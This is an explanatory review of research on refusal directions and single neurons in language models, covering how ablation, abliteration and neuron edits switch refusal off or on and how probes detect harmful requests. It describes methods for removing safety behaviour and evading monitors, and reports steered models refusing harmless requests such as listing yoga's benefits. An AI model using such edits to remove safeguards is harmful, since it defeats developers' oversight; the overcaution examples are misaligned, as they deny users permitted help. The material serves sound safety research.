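# Whether centralized internal bottlenecks make AI models easier both to steer and to hijack

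## What an internal bottleneck is, and what it means to steer or hijack a model

An internal bottleneck in a language model is a small set of directions, neurons or components that a behaviour must pass through to take effect. Refusal is the best-studied case. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline harmful requests, and in many models that outsiders can inspect, refusal depends heavily on one measurable signal inside the network. A developer can strengthen that signal to make the model refuse more often, but someone else can remove it to make the model answer requests its developer meant it to decline.

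The same property may therefore make a model easier both to control and to hijack. If so, work that makes a model easier to monitor and adjust also makes it easier to subvert. This depends on what the signal is, who can alter it, and what counts as a successful attack.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a small model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. Large models have more layers and more numbers per activation.

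The layers share one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Bottlenecks can form there because the stream is, as *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a shared communication channel. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it, so editing the stream at one point changes what the later layers receive.

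A direction is a unit vector, or arrow of length one, in this space of activations. How far an activation points along the arrow is a single number that measures how strongly some feature is present. Researchers have found directions that track features such as truth, sentiment and humor.

To find one for refusal, they subtract averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each of their chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. At a given layer and token position they averaged the activations for each set and took the difference:

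r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Features the two sets share, such as being short instructions in English, largely cancel, leaving the average difference between the sets. Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction, r̂.

The subtraction yields a candidate vector at every layer and at several token positions. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in held-out prompts while changing other behaviour least. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the vector does when someone intervenes on it. Its meaning is less certain, and Arditi and colleagues allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites Petrov's finding that harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones gave no working refusal direction.

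### Reading, adding and removing

An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how people use a direction. If an activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), reading the activation along that direction gives 3. Adding five units of the direction to the activation gives (8, 4), and removing the direction gives (0, 4). Neither edit changes the second number, so in the best case an edit can change one behaviour and leave the others alone. Real features overlap, so real edits rarely change only one behaviour.

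A probe reads a model's internal state without changing it. It is a small classifier, often linear, that takes an activation and returns a property such as "this request is harmful". In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a probe at an early layer of Llama-2-13B scored 0.971 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Positions along the refusal direction also had a correlation of 0.963 with how often an attack succeeded. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) uses refusal signals only to detect jailbreaks, and argues that a reading taken only at the last token, or averaged over the sequence, is too weak to do this.

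A good reading does not establish a bottleneck, though. A probe may pick up a signal that merely accompanies refusal and that the model never uses. To show that behaviour passes through a direction, researchers have to intervene on it:

- *Adding* replaces an activation x with x + αr, where α sets the strength. If harmless requests now draw refusals, the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour.
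- *Removing*, or directional ablation, replaces x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ᵀx is the reading along the direction. If harmful requests now get answers, the behaviour needed the direction.

Arditi and colleagues saw both effects in 13 open chat models. They also showed that the removal can be made permanent by replacing each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW. The model can then no longer write along r̂, so its activations don't need to be corrected while it runs. This is the basic form of abliteration, an edit of the weights that removes refusal without training on harmful examples. Editing a model with 70 billion parameters this way cost them less than five dollars of computing.

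Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to, removing from or rescaling its internal activations. Hijacking means making a model act against its developer's intent by suppressing or driving the same internal signals. Both can use the same arithmetic. For example, a developer whose model refuses harmless questions about medicines (over-refusal) might fix this by subtracting some of the refusal direction, while an attacker who wants answers to harmful questions would subtract all of it.

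### Who can reach the signal

The user of a hosted model controls only text. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an adversary who submits one prompt, sees one response, and cannot see the weights, the training data or the system's hidden instructions. Such a user attacks with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. One variety is the adversarial suffix, a string found by an optimization procedure that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to the end of a harmful request. The text changes the model's activations only through the model's ordinary computation.

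Researchers disagree about how much experiments with direct edits reveal about a user who can only write prompts. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces the internal state that steering creates. Prompts are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the states they can produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steering vector almost never moves an activation from one such point exactly onto another. Searches in three open models also found no matching prompts. Mishra and colleagues conclude that easy steering is not evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts. They are right that the inference needs separate support, but the theorem covers only exact matches. A jailbreak only has to lower the refusal signal enough for the model to answer, whatever the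 rest of the activation looks like. Experiments on text attacks are needed to test whether prompts can do that.

A fine-tuning customer has more control over the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and some companies sell it as a service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer uploads data and observes the resulting model's output. The company keeps the weights, so the customer cannot pick out a direction and delete it, but training on the right data may still weaken it. OpenAI is restricting this route. Under its timetable, organizations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning lost the option on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027.

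Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters, then read and edit them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that downloaders can also switch off any external filter, retrain the model, and share the result, beyond the reach of central monitoring. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

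The developer of a hosted model can change an internal bottleneck directly, while users can influence the bottleneck only through their inputs. With an open-weight model, an attacker can also change it directly, and can do so after the developer has released the model.

### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under an attack, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Many studies give the attacker several tries at each request and count a success if any try works, which can greatly increase the rate. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 90 tries will work about 60% of the time.

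The choice of judge matters even more. The simplest method, keyword matching, looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and counts the attack as successful if they are absent. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages that are scarce in training data, and tried them on three models. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching, but in only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Much of the gap is explained by a check of 50 final responses from one model, 31 of which only translated the request back into English. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human labels and 1 is perfect agreement, Young reports scores of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for a trained classifier called WildGuard, and about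 0.81 for language models fine-tuned for the job.

A model that no longer says "I can't" may still be unable to help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) proposed scoring willingness and capability together, after finding that jailbreaks which got past safety training tended to make models less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put a number on the loss. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, whose right answers are known, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. The "tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

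tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

For some attacks it reached 92% on mathematics, and for others it was close to zero.

Stronger models lose less capability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and measured an average loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Developers can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will be much less capable.

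Edits to the weights raise the same issue, because removing refusal doesn't give a model new skills. Carleo and colleagues asked coding models to insert a known type of security flaw into safe programs. Abliteration cut refusals to zero or nearly zero at every model size, but the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 25–48% of cases, compared with 88–97% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

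Success rates from different studies are therefore rarely comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken the usual comparisons to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. A difference within one experiment that uses the same requests, judge and number of tries is much better evidence than a difference between two papers.

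### Three claims

The idea that bottlenecks make models easier both to steer and to hijack combines three claims, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for all three.

**One claim is that attacks suppress the same direction or neuron that developers read and adjust.** A jailbreak that works while the refusal signal stays at full strength would be evidence against it. So would a signal that developers can read and use to increase refusal, but whose removal leaves refusal intact. The claim must also be tested separately at each level of access. An edit to the weights acts on the direction by design, so its success doesn't show that an adversarial suffix or a fine-tuning run works through the same direction.

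One claim is that the more concentrated a behaviour is inside a model, the easier the model is both to steer and to hijack. Testing this requires measuring steerability and ease of attack on several models that differ in how concentrated the behaviour is. One measure of concentration is the stable rank, which Labunets applies to the differences between the activations for individual harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. It equals 1 when all those differences lie along a single line and rises as they spread over more dimensions. In his one-billion-parameter model, a higher stable rank was associated with weaker ablation attacks. This result is evidence about hijacking from one small model and does not address steering. The claim would fail if models with concentrated refusal proved no easier to attack than others, or no easier to steer.

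The number of refusal directions may also be the wrong measure of a bottleneck, because a model could have many of them and still have a single point of failure. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that refusal in current models already involves several features and still collapses when an attack disables some of them. On the paper's account, pathways that each produce refusal independently would protect a model.

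It is not known whether the trade-off between making a model easy to steer and making it hard to hijack is unavoidable. A single model would disprove it if its developer could steer it precisely and it resisted attackers with a stated level of access, without losing ability or refusing harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, looked for something close to this by applying three training methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. No combination produced all three of the properties they wanted, which were refusal that was spread out, safety without loss of capability, and behaviour that small, targeted edits could correct. This is a reason to take the trade-off seriously, but three methods are far too few to show that avoiding it is impossible. Open-weight models need a different standard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning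 on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the attack harder, and it is more useful to measure how much fine-tuning and data the attack requires.

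## Theory: when one direction serves both the operator and the attacker

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation extends far enough along one direction. Anyone who can move the activation along that direction can then control whether the model refuses. This applies both to the operator, who runs the model and wants it to refuse harmful requests, and to an attacker who wants it to answer them.

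### Adding and removing along one direction

An activation x splits into a part that lies along the refusal direction and a part at right angles to it:

x = (r̂·x) r̂ + (everything else)

The dot product r̂·x multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, which gives the reading along the direction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, start from this split and show that the usual steering methods change only the reading. Adding αr changes it by α times the length of r, and ablation sets it to zero. A third edit, x − r̂(r̂·x) + c r̂, ablates the direction and then adds back a chosen amount, so the reading becomes c whatever it was before.

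In an invented model, each activation has three numbers, and the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by r = (1, 2, 2). The length of r is 3, so r̂ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The model refuses when the reading along r̂ is above 3.

| Activation | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request: (3, 0, 0) | 1 | Answers |
| Harmless request plus r: (4, 2, 2) | 4 | Refuses |
| Harmful request: (3, 3, 3) | 5 | Refuses |
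| Harmful request minus r: (2, 1, 1) | 2 | Answers |
| Harmful request, ablated: (4/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 0 | Answers |

Adding r makes the model refuse a harmless request, and subtracting it makes the model answer a harmful one. Neither edit changes the components at right angles to r. Suppose that twice the first number minus the second tracks the topic of the request. For the harmful request, this value is 3 before and after either edit, so the model still has the information about the topic that it needs to write a useful answer.

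The smallest shift that works also lies along the same line for the operator and the attacker. A shift δ changes the reading by r̂·δ, which can't exceed the length of δ and equals it only when δ points along r̂. Moving the harmful request down to the threshold, or the harmless one up to it, takes a shift of length at least 2. Similarly, for small shifts under any smooth refusal score, the direction in which the score falls fastest is the reverse of the direction in which it rises fastest.

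A stronger refusal signal helps only against pushes of a fixed size. If training doubled the harmful reading to 10, subtracting r would leave 7 and the model would still refuse. But ablation would still set the reading to zero.

Ablation assumes that a reading of zero means "no refusal", but Marshall and colleagues object that typical activations are often far from zero. If the threshold and every reading in the example were 6 higher, harmless requests would read about 7 and harmful ones about 11. Ablation would then set the reading to zero, a value that the model's later layers never normally receive. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, ablating the refusal direction produced gibberish. Marshall and colleagues corrected for this by first setting the reading to its average on harmless requests and then adding αr. With α = 0 the reading equals the average for harmless requests, and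 with α = 1 it equals the average for harmful ones.

After the correction, the recurrent model gave a coherent answer to a harmful request. In Llama 3 8B, one of the ten models tested, setting α to −0.5 or 1.5 nearly determined whether the model refused, regardless of the prompt. More precise steering gave the operator better control over the model, but it also let an attacker jailbreak it more reliably.

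### When any of several signals can trigger refusal

The symmetry depends on there being one signal. Suppose instead that refusal fires when any of k signals passes its threshold, and that the signals lie along directions at right angles to one another. On a harmful request each signal stands a distance a above its threshold, and on a harmless request each stands a below. To cause a refusal, the operator has to raise one signal by a. To prevent one, the attacker has to lower all k of them by a, and by Pythagoras' theorem the smallest joint shift has length

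√(a² + a² + … + a²) = a√k

With nine signals, the attacker needs a shift three times as long as with one, while the operator's effort stays the same. This illustration shows that easy steering doesn't logically require easy hijacking, but it isn't a finding about real models.

Overlap between the signals quickly shrinks the advantage, because one push then lowers several at once. If every pair of directions has cosine ρ, the attacker's cost is

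a√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

At ρ = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, an attacker needs a change of only 1.34a to suppress nine signals, and never needs more than 1.42a, however many signals there are. Even signals at right angles in ordinary geometry aren't guaranteed to be independent. If all nine come from a single earlier signal for harm, an attacker can suppress them all by lowering that one. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a different measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which right angles do mean that two concepts don't interfere.

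How later layers combine the signals matters as much as how many there are. If those layers add the nine signals and compare the total with one threshold, refusal again depends on a single direction, the sum. This is one possible explanation for the collapse of multi-feature refusal that *Fail-Closed Alignment* describes.

Ablation can exploit the same weakness. If all nine signals always rise together by equal amounts, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages points along their sum, and ablating that one direction removes all nine. If each harmful request raises only one signal, ablating the average direction leaves eight-ninths of that signal in place, and the model may well still refuse. Redundancy therefore protects a model best when the signals respond to different things. Even then, the factor of √k hinders only attackers who can't push very far. Someone who can edit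 the weights and has found all nine directions can remove nine almost as easily as one.

Extra detectors also cause more false alarms. If each of nine detectors wrongly fires on 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the model refuses 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%, of harmless requests. To get back to 1% overall, the operator has to cut each detector's false-alarm rate to 0.11%. If readings are normally distributed, this means raising each threshold from 2.33 to 3.06 standard deviations above the harmless average. If harmful requests are 5 standard deviations above that average, the margin a falls from 2.67 to 1.94, and the change an attacker must make to evade all nine detectors is about 2.2 times as large as with one detector, instead of 3 times.

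The operator can do better by requiring more than one signal. If refusal needs m of nine signals, the operator must raise m of them and the attacker must suppress 10 − m. The table uses the same 1% error rate for each detector and the same margin a. Like the other examples, it is only an illustration.

| Signals needed | Operator's shift | Attacker's shift | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
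| 1 of 9 | a | 3a | 8.6% |
| 2 of 9 | 1.4a | 2.8a | 0.34% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.2a | 2.2a | About 1 in 80 million |
| 9 of 9 | 3a | a | Practically none |

Requiring two signals appears to keep nearly all of the protection while refusing fewer harmless requests than a single detector would. However, the false-alarm figures assume that detectors make unrelated mistakes, and detectors produced by the same training on the same data probably share many of theirs.

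Steering is also harder when refusal depends on many signals. An operator who wants to reduce refusals in general has to lower many signals at once, as an attacker does. Correcting a single false alarm is easier because usually only one or two signals have fired by mistake, and an operator who can see which ones can lower only those.

Similar trade-offs appear in biology and engineering. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology*, define a bow tie as a layered structure whose middle layers have far fewer components than its inputs and outputs. Csete and Doyle (2004), in *Bow ties, metabolism and disease*, argue that such structures balance efficiency, robustness and the capacity to evolve, but have "predictable fragilities". Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, measured a related fragility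 in simulated networks that depend on a few highly connected hubs. Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average distance between the remaining nodes unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. A single refusal direction is likewise more sensitive to targeted changes than to random ones. In an activation of 2,304 numbers, a random push has only about 2% of its length along r̂, while a targeted push has all of it. The analogy fails in two respects. The network results describe the effects of removing nodes or links, as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* makes explicit, whereas an attacker can turn a neural signal up or down by degrees. Losing its hubs also cripples the whole network, while removing refusal is useful to an attacker because the rest of the model keeps working.

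### Reading a property and causing a behaviour

The three-number model used r̂ both to read the refusal signal and to change it, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. For example, suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature lies along (−1, 1), which is not perpendicular to it. A statement with truth value t and an amount f of the other feature has the activation (t − f, f). A probe along (1, 1) adds the two entries and recovers t exactly. For steering, adding (1, 0) raises t by one and leaves f alone, but adding (1, 1) raises t by two and f by one. The probe needs its second entry to cancel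 interference from the other feature, but that entry also changes the other feature when someone steers with the probe.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the general form. Let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary among examples of the same class. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear probe points along

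w = Σ⁻¹r

where r is again the difference of means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which activations vary a lot for irrelevant reasons. If activations vary equally in every direction, w and r coincide. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the two and found that, in all three of their models, the best one for probing was not the best one for steering.

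A probe can read a property from a direction that has no effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a direction causally disconnected. Activations along it vary with the property, but the matrices that carry the activation onward map the direction to zero. Probes can easily end up relying on directions like this. In one test system in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), an ordinary least-squares probe put 91.5% of its weight on a single direction along which the activations hardly varied.

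Makelov and colleagues also describe dormant directions, which are normally inactive but can change the model's behaviour when someone pushes along them. Combining a dormant direction with a disconnected one can mislead an experimenter. Suppose the disconnected direction has a value of 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, while the dormant direction has a value of 0 on both. If an experimenter copies the value along the diagonal between them from a harmful request into a harmless one, both values rise by 1, and the dormant direction may now trigger refusal. The diagonal then both tracks harm and causes refusal, even though the model never uses it to refuse.

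Researchers can catch this mistake by comparing the effect of one direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation. In a language task that *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits, an illusory direction cut the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole activation changed it by only 8%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where researchers look for refusal directions, less prone to this illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* is more cautious, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

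If the direction a probe reads differs from the direction that causes a behaviour, the attacker has no more difficulty than the operator, since both want the causal direction. The difference may help a monitor, because the attacker's push then has less effect on the probe's reading. If an attacker pushes an activation a distance d along the causal direction, the reading of a probe at an angle θ to that direction changes by d cos θ. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports an angle of about 83 degrees between a direction that detects made-up names and one that produces refusals. At that angle, a push of 10 units changes the probe's reading by 1.2.

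Something similar may be true of harmful requests. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that jailbreaks suppress refusal without changing the model's internal representation of harm. If so, a probe for harm could keep working after refusal has failed, at least until attackers target the probe too.

### How access breaks the symmetry

In the three-number model, both the operator and the attacker could make any shift. An attacker who can only write prompts has fewer options. Suppose no prompt can lower the refusal reading by more than 1.5 without also spoiling the answer. The harmful request's refusal reading was 2 above the threshold, so no prompt can bring it below the threshold without spoiling the answer, even though the operator can still move the reading by any amount. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can move it as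 freely as the operator can.

Mishra and colleagues proved a theorem that rules out only exact matches between prompted and steered states, so how far prompts can lower the reading has to be tested by experiment. They also compared steering with a text attack that dictates how the model's answer begins. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the text attack succeeded on 92.8% of harmful requests and steering on 99%. On a version of the model trained to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed, a method called latent adversarial training, the text attack succeeded on none of the requests, while steering still succeeded on 91%.

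That is a clear but narrow case of access breaking the symmetry between operator and attacker. It involves only one text attack, and a stronger one might have succeeded. Mishra and colleagues also scored the answers by keyword matching, the least reliable scoring method.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) offers different evidence that stronger steering doesn't always make a model more fragile. It introduces a three-billion-parameter model whose pretraining prepared it to respond to steering. Attackers who saw only the model's replies searched for suffixes that would cancel the concept it was being steered toward. Two comparison models, fine-tuned on the same steering data, were both less robust to these attacks, although one responded more strongly to steering than the new model and the other less strongly. The test measured how strongly a chosen concept appeared in the replies, and refusal may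 behave differently.

Prompts may also defeat refusal through a different mechanism from steering. Mishra and colleagues filled the prompt of a one-billion-parameter Llama model with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. As they raised the number of examples to 64, the attack succeeded more often, but the model's activations moved further from those produced by steering. They conclude that prompting and steering work by different means. However, they measured distance across the whole activation, and a long prompt full of examples changes many things besides refusal. The component along the refusal direction could have fallen while the overall distance grew, in which case both attacks would have suppressed the same signal.

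## Experiments that switch refusal on and off through one direction or one neuron

The three-number model refuses because of a single signal. Researchers test whether real models do the same by editing their internals and observing how their answers change.

### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2024 on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They chose each model's direction using 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that they had not used to compute it. They tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering subjects such as fraud, malware and harassment, and tested adding it on 100 harmless instructions.

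Before any edit, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. Ablating the direction made them refuse few harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse most harmless ones. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. The safe share stayed higher because some answers neither refuse nor do harm. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained that it is round. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

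An edit like this might only stop a model from producing the words "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues guarded against that by searching for the direction only in the first 80% of layers, because later layers are closer to where the model picks its next word. They also asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a refusal sentence, and it did, so the edit had changed whether the model refuses without removing its ability to produce refusal phrases.

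Adding the direction r at a single layer was enough to switch refusal on. To switch it off, the researchers ablated r at every layer and token position, which prevents later layers from writing it back. Subtracting r at one layer switched refusal off about as well but did more damage to ordinary answers. In Llama-3 8B, the loss on the model's own harmless answers (a measure of how badly it predicts them) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Subtraction moves harmless requests as far as harmful ones, which pushes the harmless ones outside their normal range.

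Making the ablation permanent lowered scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by less than 1% on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested motives for the secrecy. Removing refusal seems to have also made the model somewhat less likely to contradict a user.

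### From 3% of the weights to a single neuron

Researchers already knew that a small part of a model could carry much of its refusal behaviour. A few months earlier, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had searched for that part in the weights of two Llama-2 chat models. They separately estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. Deleting the weights that mattered most for refusal lowered Llama-2 7B's average accuracy on six tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, because many of those weights also matter for ordinary tasks. So they deleted only weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights this way raised the attack success rate, measured by keyword matching, from zero to over 90% and kept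 accuracy above 0.5.

Later work targeted neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, which computes thousands of intermediate numbers from the residual stream. Each number is the value of one neuron. A neuron with value h adds h·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron.

In *NeuroStrike*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues trained a probe in each of these blocks to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then flagged the neurons that the probe weighted most heavily. Setting the flagged neurons, about 0.4% of the total, to zero raised average attack success across 11 models from 12.1% to 76.9%. Two of the models, both from DeepSeek, had answered many harmful requests before the edit. Across the other nine, average attack success rose from about 2% to 75%.

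This group of neurons is large, and removing it weakens refusal gradually, although Wu and colleagues call it "a single point of failure". Zeroing a quarter of it, beginning with the earliest layers, raised average attack success only to 15.9%, and zeroing half raised it to 45.8%. The full edit also lowered benchmark scores more than directional ablation usually does, including a drop of 6.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

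The flagged neurons kept their role when other developers fine-tuned the models. Wu and colleagues identified the neurons in the original models, then zeroed the same ones in 11 fine-tuned versions built for purposes such as medicine, finance and Japanese. Attack success rose from 25.1% to 78.5%. This stability should help a developer reuse a monitor across versions of a model, but it also lets an attacker target the same neurons in each version.

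Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, narrowed the target to one neuron. They studied five Qwen3 models (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and two Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion). Models of this size have between hundreds of thousands and more than two million neurons. They ranked neurons by how differently they respond to harmful and harmless prompts and by how much a small change in each would affect the chance of refusal. They tried the top five in each model on 191 harmful requests, kept the most effective one, and tested it on the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

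In the simplest version, they held the neuron at one fixed value while the model read the prompt and wrote its answer. In a second version, they adjusted the value for each prompt. They compared both with ablating a refusal direction computed from the same training prompts. The table gives averages over the seven models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Edit | Attack success (language-model judge) | Attack success (Llama Guard 3) | Change on MMLU | Change on GSM8K |
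|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, fixed value | 91.7% | 91.9% | −8.8 points | −1.2 points |
| One neuron, adjusted to each prompt | 90.4% | 90.1% | −0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Refusal direction ablated | 93.1% | 91.6% | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |

The language-model judge counted an attack as successful if the answer was coherent and did not refuse. A second measure counted it as successful if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged the answer as unsafe. By the judge's measure, the fixed-value edit succeeded on 77% of requests in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and on 98% in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The edit lowered general-knowledge scores by as much as 18.2 points, in Llama-3.1-70B.

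The adjusted version barely lowers capability scores, but those scores are weak evidence about the quality of the answers an attacker wants. It measures the neuron's natural value on the prompt and makes a large change only if the neuron has responded as it does to harmful requests. The neuron hardly responds to harmless prompts, so the edit does very little on ordinary test questions and the scores stay about the same. On a harmful request the edit is close to full strength, and the quality of the answer could suffer as much as under the fixed-value edit. Neither judge checked whether the answers were correct.

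Kazemi and colleagues applied the same search to individual entries of the residual stream and found them less effective than single neurons. The best entry gave 45% attack success in Llama-3.1-8B and 39% in Qwen3-8B.

To switch refusal off, the researchers held the neuron's activation well outside its usual range, on the opposite side of zero from its response to harmful prompts. Their search also tried setting the activation to zero, but zero was not the best value in any of the seven models. Changing the activation from h to m adds (m − h)w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output weight vector, so the attack is a form of steering by addition. The experiment therefore shows that a large shift along w switches refusal off, but not that refusal normally depends on that neuron.

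The neurons have some connection to the refusal direction. In two of the seven models, the chosen neuron's w was more closely aligned with that direction than any other neuron's in its layer, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the cosines were only 0.19 and 0.17, so w and the refusal direction were about 80 degrees apart. The edit therefore pushed mostly in other directions, which may be part of why the fixed-value version damaged general knowledge.

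In Qwen3-14B, pushing any one of three neurons was enough to switch off refusal. If each neuron triggered refusal independently, the other two should still have triggered it. Refusal in this model may need all three, or a strong push on any one may overwhelm the same signal in a later layer.

There is much less evidence for steering towards refusal with neurons than with directions. Kazemi and colleagues show one case, in which Qwen3-14B refused to write a three-sentence love story and cited nonexistent rules.

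The researchers also hijacked three Qwen3 models by amplifying a neuron that responds to text about suicide. When they amplified it enough, the models mentioned suicide in their answers to nearly all of 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a poem about the ocean, and most of those answers remained coherent and relevant. An attacker who can edit a model may therefore be able to insert a harmful theme as well as remove a safeguard, though the researchers tested only this theme.

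### The same neuron as a detector

If developers and attackers depend on the same signal, a neuron that can switch refusal off should also be good at detecting harmful requests. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones worded to look harmful. They compared each neuron with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron caught 190 of the 200 harmful prompts (a recall of 0.950), while Llama Guard 3 caught about 167 (0.834). The neuron also raised more false alarms, about 34 against about 9, so its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was lower, at 0.848 against 0.949. These figures slightly favor the neuron because the researchers reported its results at the best threshold for this test. On a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation,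 the neuron scored 0.969 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.975.

Kazemi and colleagues found that the activation of one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B detects harmful prompts almost as well as a dedicated classifier, and that pushing this activation the other way made the model answer 98% of harmful requests. This is the most direct evidence so far that attackers can suppress the same signal that developers read. An attacker who holds the activation fixed also disables the detector, because the activation no longer depends on the prompt. They did not test the detector on jailbreaks, so its value against users who control only text is unknown.

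The other six neurons were weaker detectors, with scores between 0.853 and 0.906. The weakest detector was in Qwen3-1.7B, where the attack also did worst, and the strongest was in Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack tied for best. That pattern fits the claim that stronger concentration makes a model easier both to monitor and to attack, but it rests on those two models, since the other five had nearly identical detection scores. Directional ablation also did worst in Qwen3-1.7B, so the attack's poor result there may be due to something about the smallest model other than its neuron.

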